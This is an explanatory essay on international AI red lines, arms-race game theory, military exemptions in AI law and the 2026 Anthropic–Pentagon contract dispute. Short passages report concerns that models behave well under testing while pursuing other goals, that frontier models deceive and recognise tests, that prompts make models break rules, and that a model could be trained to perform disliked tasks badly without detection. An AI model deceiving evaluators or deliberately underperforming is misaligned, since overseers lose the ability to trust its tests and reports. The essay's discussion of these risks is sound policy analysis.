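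The OECD post replies that regulators can first draw one clear boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that is definitely not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But an agent that installs a useful programming tool might meet that definition, so the method needs better examples. The method works well for self-replication, since copying a model to another computer is an identifiable act. An arbitrary limit, such as a speed limit, can also be a good one if it leaves a margin of safety.

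Verifying compliance is a harder problem. Inspectors cannot see a weapon's autonomy from the outside, an objection Crootof also raised. The experts in London doubted that anyone could tell real human control from rubber-stamping. They also feared that a model might behave well during tests while pursuing other goals, and that governments would claim national security exemptions.

The Global Call's organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license advanced AI, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. The OECD post proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. They would have to show that a model will not cross a red line, just as the operator of a nuclear power station has to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before switching the station on.

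The same post considers whether the developers of current language models could provide such proof and concludes that "probably they cannot". Nobody fully understands how the models work, and people keep finding new prompts that make them break their rules. If regulators insisted on this proof, a red line on a single behaviour, such as never impersonating a human, would keep every current language model off the market. The post accepts this and argues that developers would then have to find safer designs. Governments that want to keep today's models will have to settle for weaker evidence, such as test results and the developer's own assessment of the risks. The laser protocol did not raise this difficulty, because states had little reason to cheat and so needed little proof of one another's compliance.

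Bans may also deprive people of something valuable. In 2015 Human Rights Watch answered this objection for autonomous weapons by pointing out that the laser protocol had not stopped anyone from using lasers for other purposes. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect self-driving cars, and it would restrict research only if the results could be used exclusively for such weapons or if the researchers explicitly intended them for that purpose.

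That answer works well for a red line on a use but poorly for a red line on a capability. A model that can find faults in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them, and a developer cannot remove the ability for one without removing it for the other. Even rules with an obvious purpose may have drawbacks. Some of the experts in London worried that strict limits on children's access to AI would deprive them of good tutoring and restrict their freedom of expression.

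People who signed the superintelligence statement have a different reply. They granted that AI tools might bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and asked for a ban only on machines far more capable than those tools. On this view, society would keep most of the benefits and postpone the rest. The delay could still do harm, since a cure that arrives ten years late can't help patients who die in the meantime. How much of that harm is acceptable depends on how likely a disaster is, and the signatories and their critics disagree about that more than about the value of medicine.

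### Progress towards the end of 2026

The Global Call's organisers described two ways governments could meet the call's deadline. The UN General Assembly could consider a resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited states to negotiate, or a group of willing states could launch treaty negotiations with a joint statement by their ministers. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines through either route.

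The organisers' account of progress up to the middle of the year lists six workshops in five countries, talks with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and some decisions by companies, such as Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use. It lists no new red line that governments adopted together. The organisers were encouraged that the same six dangers, from biological weapons to the manipulation of whole populations, came up "independently" at every workshop. But this agreement is less surprising than they suggest, because they convened the workshops.

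The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, from September, comes closest to the joint statement they had hoped for. But it does not list anything that AI must never do or open treaty negotiations, and the leaders of the United States and China did not sign it. The nearest thing those two countries have to a shared red line is still their non-binding 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

Many of the experts in London had expected this. They thought governments would probably avoid binding international limits while competing over AI, and recommended smaller steps, such as writing red lines into public procurement rules and drafting model laws that countries could adapt. Governments have not agreed even on the Global Call's example on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed in Geneva for twelve years, longer than any of its other examples.

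## The arms-race argument and the comparison with weapons of mass destruction

Governments seldom accept a red line if they expect their rivals to cross it. The AI researchers who signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons based their case on this worry. People in frontier AI policy now make a similar argument about competition between laboratories and between the United States and China, and in 2023 many of them compared the danger to nuclear war. Most of the evidence traces both ideas to nuclear history, although they resemble the case against autonomous weapons.

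### Kalashnikovs and mass destruction

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said that the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. If any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, it warned, a race would be "virtually inevitable" and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need costly materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant army could mass-produce them, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market.

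The signatories assumed without argument that no power would accept being weaker, so the others would have to follow the first. Their point about the black market is more interesting because it gives the leading power a selfish reason to hold back, as rich countries had with blinding lasers. Its lead might last only a few years before people it could not deter had the same weapons.

Russell had already made this argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he recalled coming to see the campaign's focus on accidental killings of civilians as a strategic mistake. He doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest, telling the diplomats that autonomous weapons would become cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons are scalable because nobody has to supervise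 each one. Russell later explained this to Crowder (2017) by comparing them with Google, which can serve a billion customers without employing a billion people.

The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the presentation, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspected that the United States and Britain wanted to keep their military superiority. He thought both governments had accepted the same argument before, about biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon came to believe that they would make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries.

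The comparison soon reached the public. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* came out a week after the letter, in the week of the 70th anniversary of the atomic bombings, and the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) repeated the point about scale. The best-known version is "Slaughterbots", a film under eight minutes long that Russell initiated in 2017 and the Future of Life Institute funded. In it, the head of an arms company shows off tiny killer drones on stage, and unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students. Russell showed the film at the CCW that November, and the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction.

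Russell told Crowder that he had wanted a film partly because a senior American defence official had once assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell himself feared uncontrollable AI, but his argument about weapons was a different one, and the drones in "Slaughterbots" do exactly what their owners want.

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, agreed that the technology existed but called the film "very much science fiction" (CNAS, 2017). He identified four assumptions behind it, which Mind Matters (2018) reprinted: governments mass-produce small drones for mass killing, nobody has an effective defence, governments fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and terrorists manage large coordinated attacks. After the film's defenders replied point by point, Scharre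 observed that people who agree about a technology may still disagree about how institutions will react to it (CNAS, 2018).

Scharre made the stronger argument about how likely the film's story was, but his objection does little to weaken the case for a treaty. Russell also thought that only large-scale production was dangerous, since anyone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots. He pointed out that chemical weapons are easy to make, yet the treaty against them stops anyone from mass-producing them. If mass killing by drone requires a government's factories, an agreement between governments could prevent it.

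The mass-destruction argument also leads to a narrower treaty than the moral argument does. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house, where they discussed prohibiting only small weapons that target people. Such a treaty would have let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines, which can't be launched by the million. Russell thought it would be better than nothing but would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

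### From weapons to frontier models

The idea of a race to build powerful AI is older than the letter. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model in which competing teams neglect safety to finish first. Ten years later the signatories of the pause letter complained of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff in 2025 to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

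In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The supposed race between states has higher stakes than one between companies, because a company that falls behind loses only money and customers, while a state may fear for its independence. A government can also end a race between companies in its own country by passing a law that binds them all, but nobody can pass such a law for the United States and China.

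The comparison with nuclear war became prominent in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of the fastest laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it and so publicly accepted that their work might be catastrophic, but the statement did not ask them to slow down.

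This comparison differs from Russell's, which was about what people could deliberately do with a weapon. The 2023 signatories did not specify how extinction would come about, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of both malicious use and future AIs that might threaten human existence. The evidence also differs, because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities by the time diplomats discussed controlling them, while extinction through AI is still a forecast.

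### The race as a game

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND use game theory to work out when rivals can hold back. In their model, two countries are developing AGI, and one of them is certain to get there first. Each can proceed carefully or race. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if either country races, both incur a penalty that represents the risk of a catastrophe.

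Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 2, since even the loser gets some use from the technology. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to one in four. The table gives the average result for the first country, then the second.

| First country | Second country | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
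|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Races | Careful | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Careful | Races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Races | Races | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

With a shared cost of 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 5, although both would get 6 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither country can rely on the other's promise of restraint unless somebody can punish the country that breaks it.

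With a shared loss of 3, a country that races against a careful rival gets 5, but it would get 6 by being careful too, so it has no reason to cheat. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is a race, because a country whose rival is racing gets 3 by racing too and only 1 by being careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

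The change comes at a cost of 2. Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning by a quarter, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the gain is 2. In general, restraint is stable if

c > (½ − x)(A − B),

where *c* is the shared cost, *x* is the careful country's chance against a racing one, and *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second. If the winner mostly gains, countries race. If a race mostly hurts them both, they can stop, provided that they trust each other. With a cost of 3, a country should be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below one in three. With a cost of 10, it should be careful unless that chance is above 80 percent.

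*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma in which a government's best outcome is to build them while its rival keeps to the limits. In Geneva, Russell tried to persuade governments that these weapons would do great harm to all of them, because cheap weapons would spread to everyone's enemies. The Americans and British apparently still saw the choice as a prisoner's dilemma.

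For superintelligence, the shared cost is mainly the risk of losing control. A philosophy teacher's forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a simple rule. If a country's rival has stopped, building superintelligence alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below

W / (W + D),

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If the two are equal, it is 50 percent. The harm of losing to the other side doesn't appear in the formula, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. It does matter in practice, though, since a country that dreads losing will want firmer proof that the rival really has stopped.

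The post was a reply to people who think nobody can stop the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because a country could too easily break out of it and gain a decisive lead. This is a good objection to an agreement without inspections, but a country in the stag hunt has no wish to break out if inspections are reliable. The writer Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no model because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. This difference is real, and it makes early detection more important because retaliation would come too late.

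Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would overpower any army. If so, rivals might go to war to stop it, losing control of it would be disastrous, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman concluded that a state that cares mostly about survival would prefer mutual restraint. They conceded that such a state might still build superintelligence if it saw a 10 percent risk in doing so and a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build it. Their conclusion is also weaker for a government that wants to dominate others, because it values winning more.

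*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country may be ahead. It assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins, and measures the cost of a catastrophe against the value of a safe win. In this model, restraint between two equally capable enemies is stable once the cost exceeds about 1.6 times that value. Above about 8.9 times, each country holds back even if the other races. If one country is so far ahead that it would win an even contest 88 percent of the time, the leader holds back and the country behind races when the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win. An agreement that suits the leader may therefore fail because the country behind would still choose to race.

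Roussel and colleagues describe holding back as a moratorium, but in their model a country that holds back can still win the race. Their model therefore represents slow, perfectly safe development, and a true halt might be harder to sustain.

A government may also think that both sides gain from racing. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both take risks can expect to earn more than two careful ones unless the maximum risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent. Below that level, neither player would want a treaty, even with perfect inspections. Someone who expects great benefits and little danger from AI sees the real world this way, so they will not find the mathematics of trust very relevant.

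### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned of the risks of race rhetoric itself. In a later passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a Chinese-American race for global dominance largely a fiction. He thought the real race to AGI was between mostly American companies, some of which profited from the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings.

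One criticism is that such language encourages people to race. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduced a collection of essays on this theme. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors warned that the idea of an arms race could become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. These predictions are plausible, but they don't show that any government has changed its plans because of the idea. Brin's appeal to his staff is firmer evidence that managers use the idea to make people work faster.

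Another criticism is that officials use the race to oppose limits on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The researchers behind the 2015 letter had drawn the opposite conclusion, using the prospect of a race to argue for a ban.

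One reply is that denying a real race does not slow it. A country that holds back because it wrongly believes that nobody is racing gets the worst result in the table. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI. Roussel and colleagues report that, shortly after the superintelligence statement of October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

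Both sides have a point, depending on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference, because a country races whatever it believes about the other. In a stag hunt, each country's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to race. If the shared harm is 3 and each government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is racing, both should hold back. If speeches and advertisements raise that figure to 50 percent, both should race, though nothing else has changed. The remedy is accurate information about what the other side is doing, and reassurances without inspections provide little of it.

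### Nuclear history or the weapons campaign

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some draw on the example of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Others take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, or compare control of advanced chips with control of uranium. Hendrycks, whose center published the extinction statement, worked with colleagues to adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this arrangement, each power refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects.

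These works borrow directly from nuclear history, not by way of the campaign against killer robots. But Hatz searched for works about nuclear technology and left out proposals merely to extend existing law to AI weapons, so the review cannot show how much AI policy as a whole drew on each source. Several of the early strategic studies in the review were about military AI, so military AI and wider AI policy were never completely separate subjects.

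Other evidence also points to nuclear history as the source. In the press release for the 2023 statement, Hendrycks called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb", and nobody there mentioned autonomous weapons. Two mathematicians at RAND devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Abraham and colleagues trace their work to Cold War studies of arms races. Roussel and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's statements of 2023 and 2025 but not its 2015 letter, although one of them, Aguirre, helped to found the institute. Even the claim that drones could become weapons of mass destruction came from Russell, who had spent more than a decade working on how to verify the nuclear test ban.

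The weapons campaign provided a test case for controlling advanced AI, which Aguirre called a dry run. In a Future of Life Institute podcast with Scharre, the host, Lucas Perry, asked how the world could manage larger risks from AI if it could not even agree that machines should not decide to kill. A forum post, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, also treated the weapons as practice in avoiding an arms race. In both cases, people already worried about advanced AI used the weapons debate to gauge the chances of controlling the technology.

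Nuclear history is an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Hatz found that scholars accept the term "arms race" for military AI but mostly avoid it for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many peaceful uses. Nuclear history also suggests that rivals may not agree to controls while either expects to win. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in 1946 because it would have preserved the American lead, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

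The 2015 letter is a better guide than the nuclear comparison to how AI could spread. Training a frontier model, like making a bomb, requires scarce and expensive equipment. But a finished model is easy to copy, which Hatz notes is not true of uranium. A stolen or freely released model could spread to anyone with enough computers to run it, much as the letter's signatories expected autonomous weapons to spread once the major powers had developed them.

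## The separation of military from civilian AI rules

Most general rules on AI cover only civilian uses, although the same frontier model can check invoices for a shop and sort intelligence reports for an army. Governments left military AI out of the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the mandate of the UN's new AI bodies, partly because agreement was easier without it. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether the military could use Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. No treaty or AI law settled the question, so they argued about the wording of a contract and then went to court.

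### How the exemptions are worded

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted AI systems developed or used only for military purposes. Member states later extended the exemption to defence and national security. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, had less choice because its 1949 founding statute excludes national defence from its work. The UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which the United States drafted in 2024, dealt only with the "non-military domain". The Assembly kept that limit in 2025 when it created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

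| Instrument | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Systems that also have a civilian purpose |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" | National security, but only if a party chooses to apply the convention to it |
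| General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Everything outside the "non-military domain" | Civilian AI, including frontier models |

The word "exclusively" makes the European exemption narrower than it looks. The act does not apply to the tank-hunting drone's software if the company sells it only to armies, but it does if the company also sells it to farmers for counting cattle. The maker of an ordinary commercial agent must also comply, even when an army buys the agent to run its payroll. But a company can build a separate version for armed forces, as Anthropic did for American national security agencies with Claude Gov, and the act would probably not cover such a version.

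The act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. That leaves the subject to the laws of war and forums such as the CCW.

The division also matches the split between expert communities that Chesterman describes. The military discussion grew out of arms control. Civilian AI became a mainstream subject around 2016 and attracted more attention in 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed that companies could use personal data to target voters. The exemptions probably keep these groups apart, since a government has little reason to send its arms control experts to a meeting where weapons are off the agenda.

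### Whether to leave armies out

The main argument for the exemptions is that governments will accept rules on hiring software that they would never accept on missiles. Israel and the United States both signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened, in September 2024. Both voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, although the American administration had changed by then. The Assembly adopted its 2024 resolution on civilian AI without a vote, while every resolution on autonomous weapons has met some opposition.

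Separate rules for military AI are also reasonable on principle, provided that someone writes them. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so a safety rule that required every AI system to avoid endangering life would make no sense for a weapon. Armies also can't publish their test results the way a bank might.

The objection is that the exemptions cover the cases where a state has the most power over people. The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply to a tool that ranks job applicants, but not to a system that an army uses only to choose whom to kill or an intelligence agency uses only to decide whom to watch. The exemption for national security matters as much as the one for defence, because it applies in peacetime and to a government's treatment of its own citizens.

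Excluding the military was a reasonable compromise in a first set of rules on hiring tools and credit scoring, which armies hardly need. The exclusion works much less well for frontier models, because a government can buy the same model for a civilian office and a military headquarters.

António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with an appeal for worldwide controls on AI, and he raised military AI even though the subject was excluded. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), which reprints a UN News report, describes his concern that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield. The report adds that killer robots are "already the norm" there, but the evidence activists have given for the use of fully autonomous drones does not support so strong a claim.

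Guterres told the meeting that "machines can inform, but humans must decide, and answer". He applied this to justice, healthcare and policing, but the campaign against autonomous weapons also mainly demands that a human make the decision and that a person be held responsible for it. He had asked for a treaty on those weapons in 2023, so he may well have taken the idea from that debate. It could also have come from elsewhere, because he had been calling for rules on AI in general since 2017, and judges and doctors were responsible for their decisions long before anyone proposed to automate them.

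The Dialogue may discuss only non-military AI, and a speech by the Secretary-General does not change that. The same limit applies to the scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs. Bengio told the meeting that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when somebody is testing them. The panel's mandate allows it to assess what this means for civilian users such as hospitals, but not for military users such as air forces.

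### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

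These terms did not prevent Claude from being used in targeting. Küsters and Conradie describe Claude as part of Project Maven, whose software helps operators identify targets and strike them once the chain of command approves. Anthropic therefore drew the line roughly where the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons does, between software that recommends targets to people and machines that attack by themselves.

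In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but the objection to surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law, and would become more pressing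 with a more capable model.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered on 9 January 2026 that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

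Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The measures against the company

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

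The formal designation followed on 3 March. The law behind it defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page supporting memorandum, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws.

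| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under a law on national security systems | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | Suspended the measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
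| Main reasoning | The government had punished a company for criticising it | The department had enough support for its view that Claude was a risk |

MeriTalk reported that in April the Washington judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust might be reason enough for the label.

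Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the California court contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that the designation at issue there even allowed contractors to write software for a military system with Claude, if they used it under a general licence.

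### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The Pentagon lost the broader case, in California, where Judge Rita Lin's ruling prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, although each agency may still end a contract lawfully. The Pentagon won the narrower case, in Washington, and can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon's move to other models was nearly complete.

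On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

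The breach was only partial. Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model in the spring, and Amodei discussed it at the White House on 17 April. News reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's most persuasive point is about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, granted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argued that it can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

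Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile wouldn't have time to call.

The Pentagon also said that it could not trust future versions of Claude. A new model reaches the military as a file that nobody can fully understand. A developer that objects to some use could train the model to perform that task badly, and tests might miss the fault. Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" in this way (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear resembles the worry that models will deceive their users, but the Pentagon suspected the developer instead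 of the model. Lawfare criticised the government's measures but accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about a supplier's reliability.

Anthropic's case begins with the fact that it has seen Claude fail in ways that a buyer has not. A company that thinks its product is unfit for some purpose is normally expected to say so. Anthropic had not objected to particular operations. Michael complained that an unnamed executive had questioned one, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

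Anthropic's answer to the charge of sabotage is strong. It gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, or change, update or switch off a model once the military has it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. Government lawyers eventually dropped the claim about interference during operations, relied instead on the danger of a sabotaged update, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. A saboteur would also be unlikely to say during contract negotiations which tasks it objected to.

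The courts disagreed partly about why the government acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and cited Michael's friendly email as evidence that they did not believe their own warnings. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms, Not Its Speech* (2026) states the opposite view in its title. The motive matters because the American constitution protects criticism of the government but does not oblige the government to buy on a seller's terms.

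The Pentagon had good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never denied its right to do so. The Pentagon's reasons for treating the company as a saboteur were much weaker. The appeals court's ruling does not really contradict this, because the judges asked whether the Pentagon had support for its fear of sabotage, and courts defer heavily to the executive on national security. The majority found "ample support" for that fear, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but did not have to find that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

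### OpenAI's agreement and the employees

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allowed the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes", and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A few days later OpenAI amended the agreement to strengthen its wording on the surveillance of Americans.

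The limit on weapons therefore depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes. Its current directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the tank-hunting drone could meet if officers judged the launch carefully. If a later secretary relaxed the directive, the contractual limit might also relax, unless the agreement tied that limit to the older version.

OpenAI replied that its protections went beyond written terms, because it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and cleared employees would stay involved. A model that runs only in a data centre can't operate a drone that has lost its radio link. Anthropic's limits for the military were purely contractual, and it could not see whether anyone broke them. OpenAI's approach could protect people better in practice if the company was willing to block a use that the Pentagon considered lawful.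 Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

Many employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. In March, employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The employees did not stop OpenAI's agreement, but they showed that the objection was more than one company's negotiating position.

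### A contract in place of a treaty

The dispute brought a general-purpose model into a debate among diplomats that had mostly been about drones, missiles and guns. Chesterman thought it might blur the boundaries between the expert communities. The description of an autonomous weapon that governments agreed on in September 2026 could cover a language model that chose a drone's targets, as one of the "technological components operating together". But the CCW's discussions concern what states do with weapons, and put no duties on the company that trained the model.

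The phrase "all lawful uses" permits most autonomous weapons, because neither American law nor any treaty the United States has joined bans them as such. If the country had joined a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, the Pentagon's clause would have excluded those weapons, and Anthropic would have had less to ask for.

Anthropic could set terms by contract with the consent of one buyer, whereas the Geneva talks involve 128 governments. It could write those terms for a particular technology and apply them as soon as the buyer signed. A company can also revise its terms whenever it releases a new model, while a treaty takes years to write.

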